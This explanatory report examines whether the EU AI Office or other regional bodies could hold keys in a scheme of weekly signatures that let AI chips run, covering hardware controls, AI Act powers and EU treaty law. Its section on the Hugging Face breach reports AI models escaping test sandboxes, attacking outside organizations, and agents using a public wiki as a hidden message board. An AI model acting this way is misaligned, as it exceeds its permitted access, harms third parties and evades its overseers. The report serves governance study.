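# The EU AI Office and other regional bodies as signers of AI chip authorizations

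## What would it mean to sign for the world's AI chips?

AI chips are specialized processors that train and run artificial intelligence systems. Developers of the most capable systems install them in data centres, sometimes more than 100,000 at a time. Some proposals for governing AI would let these chips run only if several international bodies approved them every week, each using its own secret key. Could the European Commission's AI Office hold one of those keys, or could another regional body, such as the African Union or the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN)?

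No such scheme exists yet, so the question is whether the EU AI Office or another regional body would be suited to sign if one were created. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain the interest in chips: anyone can copy data and algorithms, but a chip is a physical object that its holder can withhold from others, and a handful of firms dominate chip design and manufacture.

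### Signatures and trusted hardware

A digital signature uses a pair of large, related numbers called the secret key and the public key. The signer keeps the secret key private and publishes the public key. The signer computes a signature from the message and the secret key, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message. Without the secret key, nobody can in practice produce a signature that passes, and changing one character of the message makes the check fail. Phones already use this method to reject software updates that do not come from the manufacturer.

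For AI chips, the message could be as short as the number of the current week. The manufacturer would store the public keys in trusted hardware, a small protected processor that the chip's owner cannot reprogram. Each week this processor would check for new signatures, and if one were missing, it would stop the AI chip or slow it down. Each of these periodic approvals is called an authorization signature, and a signer is a body that holds one of the secret keys and decides each period whether to sign.

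The trusted hardware also needs a reliable way to track time, since an owner who could turn back its clock could keep using an old signature. O'Gara and colleagues list real-time clocks and counters that only count upward among the components of hardware controls. In schemes where chips report their own location, an attacker who extracts a chip's private key can fake the location, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. A chip that only checks signatures needs only public keys, so it has no secret key to steal. An attacker would have to disable the check on each chip or target the signers, who hold the private keys.

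### Buterin's proposal

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, gave the fullest statement of the idea in a few paragraphs of *d/acc* (January 2025), an essay about technologies that favour defence and spread power. He was answering a criticism from AI safety researchers that if AI that far exceeds human abilities may be only a few years off, building defences is too slow, and somebody also has to hold back the dangerous work.

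He would first make users, deployers and developers of AI liable for the harm it does, and perhaps also the owners of badly secured equipment that an AI takes over. He would turn to chips only if liability proved too weak. The goal would then be the ability to impose what he calls a soft pause, cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one to two years at a critical moment so that people could prepare.

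1. Makers of industrial-scale AI hardware would build in a trusted chip. Consumer devices would stay outside the scheme.
2. The hardware would go on running only if it received three of three signatures once a week.
3. The signatures would come from major international bodies, at least one of them without military affiliation.
4. Each signature would be device-independent, which means that one signature is valid for every governed chip and nobody can authorize one machine without authorizing all the others.

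Buterin suggests that chips could optionally also require proof that the signers had published their signatures on a blockchain, a shared public record. This would be a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. He does not explain what the requirement would guard against. The most likely danger is a signer who publicly refuses to sign but privately gives a signature to a favoured data centre.

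He doesn't name any bodies in the essay or say whether he had in mind United Nations agencies, regional organizations, or something new, so the case for any particular signer is an inference from his requirements.

Those requirements make more sense given Buterin's view that militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe. He expects governments to exempt their own armed forces from any safety law they pass. Governments can add exemptions to a legal shutdown order one by one, which is much harder with a signature that works for all chips or none. For a related reason, he objects to export controls, because they depend on trusting one's own side and distrusting the other. He would rather limit everyone equally. He also argues that the ability to pause burdens developers little until someone uses it, and that the nuisance of fetching a signature every week would discourage governments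 from extending the scheme to laptops.

He writes that liability and the pause button are both flawed, and that both are stopgaps because what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

The figure of 90 to 99% also assumes that nearly all of the world's computing power comes from chips that contain the check, since withholding a signature stops only those chips. If they supplied 60% of that power, a refusal could cut at most 60%. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Any chips made without the trusted hardware would escape a soft pause until their owners retired them or fitted them with it. Engineers might be able to add it afterwards, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers retrofitted designs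 as well as integrated ones. Hidden chips are harder to deal with. *How to Catch a GPU* finds that satellites reliably detect data centres drawing more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. A soft pause would therefore work best while dangerous work still needs very large sites, which fits Buterin's description of it as a way to buy time.

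### Licences and shared rules

Most related proposals give their authorities finer control. O'Gara and colleagues use the term "offline licensing" for a system in which a high-performance chip operates only if it has a licence, and they suggest it for times of high risk or for dealing with less trusted actors. Such a licence is a cryptographic permission for one device or one owner, which the issuer can grant to some and refuse to others. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found licensing through the chip's built-in software in three and kill switches in four.

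Licences let an authority stop a laboratory that breaks the rules without stopping a hospital's chips. They also let the issuer reward friends and punish rivals, so a state that depended on foreign licences would have reason to worry. A device-independent signature works on every chip, so the signer can't use it to favour some users over others, but it also can't stop a single company it suspects without stopping everyone. Refusing to sign would be so drastic that a signer could hardly threaten it over a small violation, and ordinary rule-breaking would have to be dealt with in some other way.

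With flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, states would agree on rules and the chips would apply them. A protected processor beside each AI chip would check or restrict what the chip does. The original idea came from the researcher David Dalrymple. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), he imagined a public set of rules that many parties could agree on and update. Each device would enforce the rules itself, without any authority needing to know who owned it or where it was. The report concludes that key aspects of this vision are probably infeasible for the first versions, for both technical and political reasons.

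A quorum of states could still control the rules. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes devices that accept a new ruleset only if all participants, or a large fraction of them, have signed it. It also discusses updates that expire and a baseline ruleset as a fallback. A regional body with a key in such a system would approve or block changes to the rules, presumably after long negotiation, whereas Buterin's signer decides each week whether the world's AI is safe enough to leave running. An organization used to making law might be better suited to the slower task, and a missed signature would matter less if the chips had a baseline to fall back on.

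### How much of the hardware exists

The mechanisms that would make a chip stop are mostly still being researched. In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the verification methods they studied needed years of development, although they thought engineers could design and test one version of a FlexHEG in under two years. A year later, in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) still singled out hardware modifications as not all ready to deploy. The main difficulty is tampering, since the owner keeps the chip in its own building and may be a state. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) therefore add inspectors and tamper-proof cameras to the chip controls in their regime, with a complete shutdown of the facility as the last resort.

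Buterin expects random inspection to show whether chips comply. In Aarne and Petrie's factory example, inspectors thoroughly test one finished device in a thousand, and someone has slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production. The chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63%. That might deter a cheat, but there is still about a 37% chance of missing the whole batch, so Aarne and Petrie combine sampling with several other checks.

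Tracking is much further along. A method that infers a chip's location from signal delays has worked in demonstrations on Nvidia's H100, according to Dorsey (2026) in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*. In the United States, the Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to carry some safeguard against smuggling. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). By 4 December, congressional leaders had agreed to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress had yet to pass, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The same article reports that Nvidia had said it would require some cloud companies abroad to adopt its tracking software. None of this amounts to an authorization signature. The committee's text,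 quoted by Rehman (2026) in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, is meant to detect whether someone has diverted a chip, and periodic audits could satisfy it. The law would give chip makers practice in building security features for governments, but it would not require a way to stop a chip once it has been located.

### The AI Office as a candidate

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It supervises general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many products, under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Providers of the most capable models have extra duties because these models carry what the Act calls systemic risk, the possibility of large-scale harm. The Act uses the amount of computation used to train a model as one marker of that risk. Al Ramiah and colleagues note favorably that the Commission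 can revise the computation threshold without the full approval of the European Parliament. The Office is a natural body to consider as a signer because it already treats computing power as a sign of danger, but its powers concern models and their providers, and it has no mandate over chips.

### Two ways to go wrong

A signer may wrongly refuse to sign because it misreads the evidence or gives way to political pressure. It may also fail to act because a court has frozen its decision or its staff have lost access to the key. A missing signature stops the chips whatever the reason. Buterin's rule requires all three signers to sign, so one such failure is enough to halt every governed chip in the world, along with the services that run on them.

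The opposite error is to sign when the signer should have refused, which would keep the chips running while an AI system does serious harm. A thief with the signer's key could do the same. Under the three-out-of-three rule, any other signer can still prevent this by refusing. Buterin's design therefore guards well against wrongful approvals but poorly against wrongful stops. A looser k-of-n rule, under which k of the n signers suffice, would make wrongful stops less likely, but it would also make wrongful approvals easier.

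A signer could also correct one error faster than the other. Signing late could restart the chips within hours, though it could not undo the losses from the interruption. A signature already given would hold until its week ran out, unless the designers added a way to revoke it, and a week may be a long time in the emergency Buterin has in mind.

### Five tests for a signer

A signer would first need legal power. Publishing a signature requires little authority, but the signer would need a legal basis for taking on the task and for refusing to sign, and that basis would have to survive a challenge from companies whose chips had just stopped working. Somebody must also oblige manufacturers to install the hardware. Only a few regional bodies have supranational power, which lets them bind member states or firms directly without each state's consent to each decision.

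The ability to judge is the harder requirement. Buterin's trigger is a set of warning signs that a nearly superintelligent AI has begun acting in ways that risk catastrophe, and someone has to recognize those signs in time. Al Ramiah and colleagues doubt that tests of dangerous capabilities can serve as the main trigger, because such tests miss failures nobody has thought of, and they prefer a limit on computation. A signer could adopt such a limit, but it would still need people who could tell when the limit was out of date.

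Independence matters because three signers who answer to the same government are in effect one signer. Buterin explicitly asks only that one of the three have no military affiliation, which does not address pressure from civilian ministries or from the companies that own the chips.

Each body must also sign reliably. A weekly scheme requires 52 signatures a year from each one, even during holidays, budget disputes and changes of leadership. Each body must also keep its key safe for as long as the chips remain in use.

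Those bound by the signatures would also have to accept them. States that distrust the signers can build chips without the check, or refuse to buy chips that have it. They may also distrust the hardware. Aarne and Petrie expect sufficiently suspicious governments to insist on a design made jointly from scratch, for fear of hidden back doors. The reaction to the American bills is an early sign of how sensitive the matter is. The bills would track chips and restrict sales but would not let a foreign body switch anything off, yet Beijing denounced them in July 2026 as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A device-independent signature would at least treat Chinese and American chips alike, but China would still have to accept that a foreign body could stop its data centres by declining to sign.

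## What can the EU AI Office do today, and does any of it reach chips?

The AI Office can make a developer hand over information about a model, open the model for testing, reduce its risks or take it off the European market. It has no power to stop, slow down or license a chip. Its powers apply to providers, the companies that develop general-purpose models and offer them in the EU, wherever those companies are based. The Commission could start enforcing the rules against them on 2 August 2026. AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes falls outside the AI Act.

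### Who decides

The powers usually attributed to the AI Office legally belong to the Commission. The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and the Commission entrusts the work to the Office. The Act defines the Office as a function of the Commission, so a reference to the Office counts as a reference to the Commission. In practice, the Office's staff talk to the companies, test models and prepare the case, and the Commission decides whether to restrict a model or fine its provider.

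If the EU became a signer under these arrangements, the Commission would therefore hold the power to refuse, and the Office would advise it or act in its name.

### From a question to a recall

The mildest power is in Article 91. The Commission may ask any provider for the documents the Act requires it to keep, and for anything else the Commission needs to check compliance. It doesn't have to suspect a violation first. The documents include how much computation was used to train the model and how long the training took, so the Office can get the company's own figures for both.

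Article 92 lets the Office test a model itself after consulting the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. It may do so when the information it has gathered is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details. Evaluators can ask for the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. They can make the provider switch off any logging that would show what they tested. The Commission can also appoint outside experts, but it must first check their ties to providers, including any contracts from the past 12 months.

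The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can ask for risk reduction only where an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU. The condition for a recall, the harshest measure, is looser on paper, since the step need only be necessary and appropriate. A court would still expect strong reasons for a recall, because EU law requires every measure to be proportionate.

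Before any of this, the Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the company under the Act. If the company offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares this to EU competition cases, which companies often settle by promising to change their behaviour.

A provider that ignores a "request" under Article 91 or 93 risks a fine. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so 3% is the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. The same limit applies to breaking the rules, giving false or incomplete answers and failing to carry out a measure. Christoph gives a lower limit of 1% for refusing information or access,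 but Article 101 contains no such tier. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It must also send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

The Commission can act faster under the July 2026 regulation, which lets it order interim measures before it opens a case, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. It needs only a *prima facie* finding of infringement, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to one. It could not use this power against a model that frightened its evaluators without breaking any rule. A company might also argue that the Commission has given itself a power that Parliament and the member states never granted, since the power appears in the Commission's own procedural rules and not in Article 93.

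### How close the law comes to hardware

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception.

An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> of these operations a second at the precision commonly used in training. If a company gets 40% of that in practice, or 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> a second, reaching the threshold takes roughly 10<sup>25</sup> ÷ (4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) = 2.5 × 10<sup>10</sup> chip-seconds, or about 290,000 days on one chip. Ten thousand H100s would reach it in about 29 days, and 100,000 in about three.

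The threshold therefore measures chips multiplied by time, and the Commission can't tell from the total how many chips a company owns, where they are or what they were used for next. A provider that exceeds the threshold has to test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft and attack. It doesn't need permission to keep computing, and after training the model can run on other chips that were never counted.

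Revising the threshold also takes time. The Commission can propose a new figure by itself, but Parliament or the Council of member states can block it by objecting within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months, under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A signer that used the threshold to decide when to refuse authorization could therefore have to rely on an outdated number for months, while making decisions every week.

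A few provisions do apply to hardware. Providers of models with systemic risk must protect both the model and its physical infrastructure, which amounts to a duty to keep intruders out. Evaluators may ask for access to the infrastructure that hosts a model, and may inspect and change the state of the system while they interact with it. But this access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, which is to learn about the model. The rules do not let the Commission keep any control over the servers afterwards.

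The Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 law that amended the AI Act and postponed its rules on high-risk uses, gave the Office more physical powers. It made the Office the only supervisor of two groups of AI systems, meaning the finished products that people use. The first is products built on a general-purpose model by the model's developer or another firm in its corporate group, with exceptions for areas such as border control and the courts. The second is AI systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines.

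For these products the Office can inspect a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and call on the police if somebody obstructs the visit. Where national law requires a judge's authorization, the Office must get it. It can charge up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover for each day that the company fails to comply. It can also seal premises for as long as the inspection requires, to preserve evidence. Sealing a server room might stop the work inside for a while, but using a seal to limit computing would go beyond that purpose. None of these powers lets officials enter data centres outside the EU, such as those in Texas or Inner Mongolia.

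### What the Commission has done since August

The Office sent its first formal questions on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their extra duties. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, more than 30 providers received requests. The questions covered safety and security, copyright, and transparency. Most went to companies that were not already in informal contact with the Office.

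The letters were titled "Simple request for information". In the Digital Omnibus, this phrase means a request that the company need not answer, although any answer must be true. For models, Article 101 does not make this distinction and allows a fine for failing to comply with a request. A provider that did not answer would risk a fine, and would also give the courts their first chance to decide whether one is allowed in such a case.

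On 11 September a journalist asked the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, about several incidents involving OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Regnier answered that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously connected a recall with particular incidents in public.

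The Office then sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Among other things, it asked whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. The Commission followed up in November by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment, security and safety practices, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

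On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, in December or possibly January. The Commission's spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Formal proceedings would be a step towards a fine. The Commission doesn't need them to evaluate a model or demand a recall, so it could already have done either in these two cases if it had judged that the facts and the law allowed it.

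Between 2 August and 6 December, a body signing chip authorizations every week would have had to make 18 decisions. In the same period, the Commission asked questions, followed up with more and read the answers. That is a normal pace for a regulator building a case that must hold up in court. The Commission has not yet had to show how fast it can move in an emergency.

### The Hugging Face breach

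Most of these questions stem from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the models exploited vulnerabilities to escape test environments meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models and datasets, through a zero-day flaw, meaning one its defenders did not yet know about. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the agent ran on two OpenAI models and that OpenAI called the event an unprecedented security incident. Anthropic disclosed a similar failure that summer, in which a Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations.

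The EU learned of the Hugging Face breach from OpenAI, which notified it under the AI Act, Euractiv reported. The duty to report serious incidents had applied for almost a year by then, but the EU could not punish violations until a few days later. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, complained in Soares's article of 30 July that Europe's response had been "silence". The next day, senior Commission officials said developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026).

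A second case shows how much the Office depends on what companies choose to tell it, and when. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Two days later the Commission said it had received an incident report. Regnier would not say when the report had arrived. The law requires providers to report without undue delay, and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known for weeks. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarized by Uuk, the signatories complain that the most demanding duties rest on the companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check these declarations, including those about the use of computing power. A signer of chip authorizations would also need to be able to check them, and much sooner.

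It is also unclear whether the Act covers what happened. It excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. A recital, one of the explanatory notes at the front of an EU law, makes a similar exception for models used solely for research, development and prototyping. *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (2024) points out that the exception ends when the provider puts the model on the market. Lawyers told Euronews that the exception puts incidents during testing outside the Office's authority.

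The Commission could answer that the Act obliges providers of models with systemic risk to assess risks that may stem from a model's *development*, a word that would seem to add nothing if everything before release were exempt. People familiar with the planned cases told Bloomberg that the breaches could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the provider was already selling the model when the test went wrong, or sells it later, the Commission can also ask whether the provider took the escape seriously in its risk assessment.

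Another possible but weaker answer is that the exclusion for testing does not cover tests "in real world conditions", and Hugging Face is outside the laboratory. The Act uses that phrase for deliberate trials of an AI system outside the laboratory, but OpenAI had been trying to keep its models inside. A company could also object to a fine for something it did before the Commission had the power to impose one.

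This uncertainty matters a great deal for a chip signer because the warning signs Buterin has in mind might well appear first in an unreleased model inside a laboratory. A signer most needs to have information and act on it at that stage, when the AI Office's legal footing is least secure.

### Recalling a model or refusing to sign

Recall is the strongest measure the Commission now has. The comparison below sets it against a refusal to sign under Buterin's scheme.

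| | Recalling a model from the EU market | Withholding a weekly signature |
|---|---|---|
| Object | One model and its provider | Every governed chip, whatever it is running |
| Territory | The EU | Every country with governed chips |
| Speed | Normally weeks or longer; faster with interim measures | At most a week, when the last signature expires |
| Evidence | Reasons that make the recall necessary and appropriate | No legal standard exists; Buterin proposes warning signs of catastrophe |
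| Judicial review | The EU courts can suspend or annul the decision | No law yet gives any court this task |

Suppose the Commission receives convincing evidence that a model on sale in Europe is secretly helping its users' computers attack power grids. It could order the provider to withdraw the model, and European customers would lose access. But the provider could still sell it in Brazil and Japan, and its engineers could still use it to build the next version. If the provider had published the weights, anyone who had downloaded them would still have a copy. A missing signature would stop all these uses of the model on governed chips, but it would also stop weather forecasts, drug research and competitors' models on those chips, and it might disable AI tools that defenders were using to protect the grid.

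The recall could start before or after the soft pause, depending on the procedure. The Act gives model providers the procedural rights that companies have under the EU's general law on product checks, according to a recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. Under that law, a company normally has at least ten working days to comment before an authority acts against it, but the authority can skip this step in urgent cases, so an interim order might take effect within days. A refusal to sign needs no order and no cooperation from the provider, but if the signers had signed on the Sunday evening, the dangerous model could run for almost seven more days.

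A recall and a refusal to sign also require different proof. To justify a recall, the Commission has to connect a danger to a particular model, and for an interim order it also needs an apparent breach of the Act. A signer could refuse without identifying a model or laboratory, perhaps because it didn't know which model was dangerous or because it feared something that several laboratories were about to do. That would be useful in a real emergency, but it would also make it harder to show that a refusal was mistaken or politically motivated.

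Courts would struggle to keep up with weekly authorizations. A company has two months to challenge a Commission decision, and the challenge does not automatically suspend the decision, though a judge may do so. For fines, the Court of Justice can also change the amount. These remedies work because a recall is a written decision with reasons and an addressee, whereas a signer may refuse by simply doing nothing. Under the EU treaties, anyone suing an institution for failing to act must first call on it to act and give it two months to respond. By then, a pause of the kind Buterin describes could be over. A judge could act sooner if the law required a reasoned decision for each refusal, but the judge might then also order the EU to sign.

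### The case for the Office as a frontier regulator

Despite these limits, no other regional body has comparable powers. Christoph ranks the Office's powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. They are binding, cover American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe, and apply to the models themselves, whereas most older technology laws deal with particular uses. One authority enforces them for 27 countries. Christoph contrasts this with the EU's data protection law, which separate national authorities have enforced slowly and unevenly.

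The Office has also begun to receive information that a signer would want. OpenAI reported an escape to it, dozens of providers have had to answer its questions, and its evaluators may demand the weights of a frontier model. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which sets out how to comply with the Act. If an international agreement needed a regional institution that already dealt with these companies and could punish them for lying, there would be few alternatives to the Office.

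National governments can act more forcefully than regional bodies can against companies in their own territory. In June 2026 the United States blocked two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Cornelißen cites this as proof of how quickly a model can disappear from the European market. The Commission's power comes from controlling access to that market. A company that could do without European customers might leave, and one that never released its most capable model could argue that it had never entered the market. Either could keep training outside the EU without the Commission's consent.

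Much of the Office's authority is also still unused. In the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, the Commission has used only the mildest of its powers. Christoph sees a precedent in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, under which the Commission opened cases against X, TikTok and others but imposed no fines in the first year. Judging by that record, the Commission seems willing to confront large companies but slow to make final decisions, which a signer of chip authorizations would have to do every week.

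## What new law would let the EU sign or refuse?

To act as a signer, the EU would need new powers to require manufacturers to build the signature check into their chips and to let an EU body hold a key and withhold its signature. The EU can create such powers only where its founding treaties allow it to act. Under Article 4 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union*, every competence that the treaties do not give the EU stays with the member states.

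No EU court or institution has ruled on chip signatures, so any view of how the treaties would apply to them is an inference from law on other subjects, such as short selling, failing banks and satellites.

### A rule for the single market

Most EU laws on products, including the AI Act, rest mainly on Article 114 of the other founding treaty, the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020). The article lets Parliament and the Council harmonize national laws to help the internal market work. The Commission proposes the law and Parliament votes by majority. The Council normally needs 15 of the 27 states, representing 65% of the EU's population, so no single government can veto the law.

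The EU could adopt a duty to install the check as a product rule. If Germany required the check and Ireland did not, manufacturers would face different rules in different countries, which is the sort of problem Article 114 is meant to solve. Opponents would answer that the law's real purpose was to prevent a worldwide catastrophe, and that a power to stop every AI chip in Europe would not help the market in chips. In 2000 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, annulled a ban on tobacco advertising on similar grounds, because much of the ban did not help trade between member states.

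The power to refuse a signature is harder to fit under Article 114, but a 2014 judgment helps. After the financial crisis, the EU let one of its agencies, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), restrict short selling in an emergency. Short sellers sell shares they do not own, hoping to profit when the price falls. The United Kingdom, then a member, asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to annul the power. Advocate General Jääskinen, who advised the Court, agreed with the United Kingdom that the power went beyond harmonization, according to the Court's *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Council & Parliament* (2013).

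The Court upheld the power anyway. It held that Article 114 can support measures on a class of products and, if necessary, individual measures concerning those products, as European Law Blog's *The legal limits to ‘agencification’ in the EU* (2014) explains. By the same reasoning, the EU could probably order a halt to a class of chips on its own market. However, the Court approved the power as a last resort for very specific circumstances, whereas a signer would decide every week whether the chips may run at all.

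Article 114 also lets individual states depart from an EU law in some cases. A government can ask to keep national rules that protect, for example, public health or the environment, and the Commission normally has six months to answer. The EU law itself may also let states take provisional measures. With a device-independent signature, these exceptions would have no practical effect, because a Portuguese hospital's AI chips would stop without the signature even if Portugal had permission to keep them running.

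### Imports and exports

Article 3 of the *Treaty on the functioning of the European Union* makes trade with the rest of the world an exclusive EU competence, so member states can legislate on it only if the EU lets them. Trade laws under Article 207, reproduced in *The Union's External Action*, follow the same voting rules as laws under Article 114. Since manufacturers outside Europe make most AI chips, a ban on importing chips without the check would cover most of the European supply. The EU could also ban the export of such chips.

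The trade power is weaker once a chip has cleared customs. A company running its chips in Frankfurt is not trading with anyone abroad, and a member state could argue that a weekly permission to compute has nothing to do with trade policy. Under Article 207, using the trade power does not change the division of competences between the EU and its members. The EU would therefore do better to combine the trade power with Article 114 than to use it alone.

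Member states have kept a large role even in export controls. The Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 (Regulation 2021/821) covers goods with both civilian and military uses, and its categories include electronics and computers, according to EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*. An exporter who needs a licence for a particular sale still applies to a national authority. The EU itself issues only general authorizations. One of these, EU001, covers exports to the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom and a few other countries, according to Lexaris' *Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). It is a standing permission written into the law, so EU officials don't examine each shipment.

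The rules also differ from state to state. Governments may require a licence for goods that are not on the list if the exporter has grounds to suspect a weapons-related or military use. A May 2026 notice in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026) lists Italy, Austria and Sweden among the states that have adopted this requirement, and Germany, France and the Netherlands among those that have not. In Belgium, it applies in Flanders and Wallonia.

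The treaties would probably let the EU centralize these decisions, since trade is already its exclusive competence. But governments that have kept control of export licensing would be unlikely to let the EU make a weekly decision about chips. These include the Dutch government, which licenses exports of the lithography machines used to make advanced chips.

### An agreement with other powers

An EU law could create one signer, but it could not create the other two or oblige the United States and China to install the check. Both would require an international agreement under Articles 216 to 218. The Council authorizes negotiations, the Commission normally conducts them, and the Council approves the result by qualified majority. Parliament must also consent to any agreement that sets up its own institutional framework, as a system of signers presumably would. Once concluded, the agreement would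 bind the member states as well as the EU's institutions.

Passing the internal chip law first would help. The EU has the exclusive right to conclude agreements that may affect its common rules, so a regulation on chips would make it harder for individual governments to insist on negotiating separately about the same subject.

The agreement would also have to say who decides from week to week whether the EU signs. The Council decides the EU's position in a body set up by a treaty when that body adopts acts with legal effects. It does so on a proposal from the Commission or the High Representative, the EU's foreign policy chief. If the signers voted together in such a body, the Commission could not choose the EU's vote alone. The Council could adopt a standing position, such as "sign unless the following conditions are met". If each signer used its key separately, the rule requiring a Council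 decision might not apply.

Any member state can ask the Court for an opinion before the EU joins an international agreement. If the opinion is adverse, the EU cannot join until the parties amend the agreement or the member states revise the EU treaties. An adverse opinion in 2014 stopped the EU from joining the European Convention on Human Rights. Under Buterin's three-out-of-three rule, a foreign signer could shut down every governed data centre in Europe by refusing to sign, and opponents would surely ask the Court whether the EU may agree to that.

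The treaties also contain emergency clauses, but these fit badly. Article 122 lets the Council adopt measures suited to the economic situation, especially during severe shortages of a product. A soft pause would cause a shortage of computing power rather than relieve one. Article 222 requires the EU and its members to help a state struck by a terrorist attack or a disaster, whereas a signer would have to act before the disaster and in every country at once.

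### Military chips

Under Article 4, national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". The AI Act excludes military AI for this reason, and an EU chip law would probably need a similar exclusion. Buterin's design doesn't include one, so the French army's chips would stop along with everyone else's unless the manufacturer had built them without the check.

Leaving the check out of military chips would defeat much of its purpose and free the users Buterin worries about most. A soft pause meant to cut 90% of the world's computing power can leave at most 10% running, and that share has to include every country's military chips as well as hidden and old chips. Armies could also concentrate their exempt chips in large data centres, where dangerous training could continue.

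Defence ministries might object even with an exemption, because they also depend on commercial cloud services and on contractors who use ordinary chips. The Court does not set EU law aside every time a state invokes national security, and it might uphold a halt that affected the armed forces only indirectly. A law that let an EU body stop an army's own chips would be much harder to defend. The safest legal route would be for each member state to join the international agreement itself and accept the signature for its military chips. Each would have to ratify the agreement, and the military chips of any state that declined would not be covered.

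### How much an agency may decide

The EU often gives technical work to agencies, but the Court limits how much discretion they can have. The limit comes from *Meroni* (1958), which distinguished clearly defined executive powers, which a judge can check against objective criteria, from wide discretion that could amount to making economic policy. Delegating such discretion "brings about an actual transfer of responsibility" (quoted in Patrin 2021). Simoncini (2025) notes that an institution that delegates a power must supervise its use, and that a later case, *Romano*, barred agencies from receiving regulatory powers.

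The short-selling case shows what kind of power passes this test today. ESMA could act only if a threat to financial markets or stability crossed borders and national authorities had failed to deal with it. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014), ESMA also had to weigh the harm its measure would do to the markets, consult the European Systemic Risk Board, and review the measure at least every three months. The Court concluded that the power was precise enough for judges to review. It also held that agencies may adopt measures of general application, which relaxed the rule in *Romano*.

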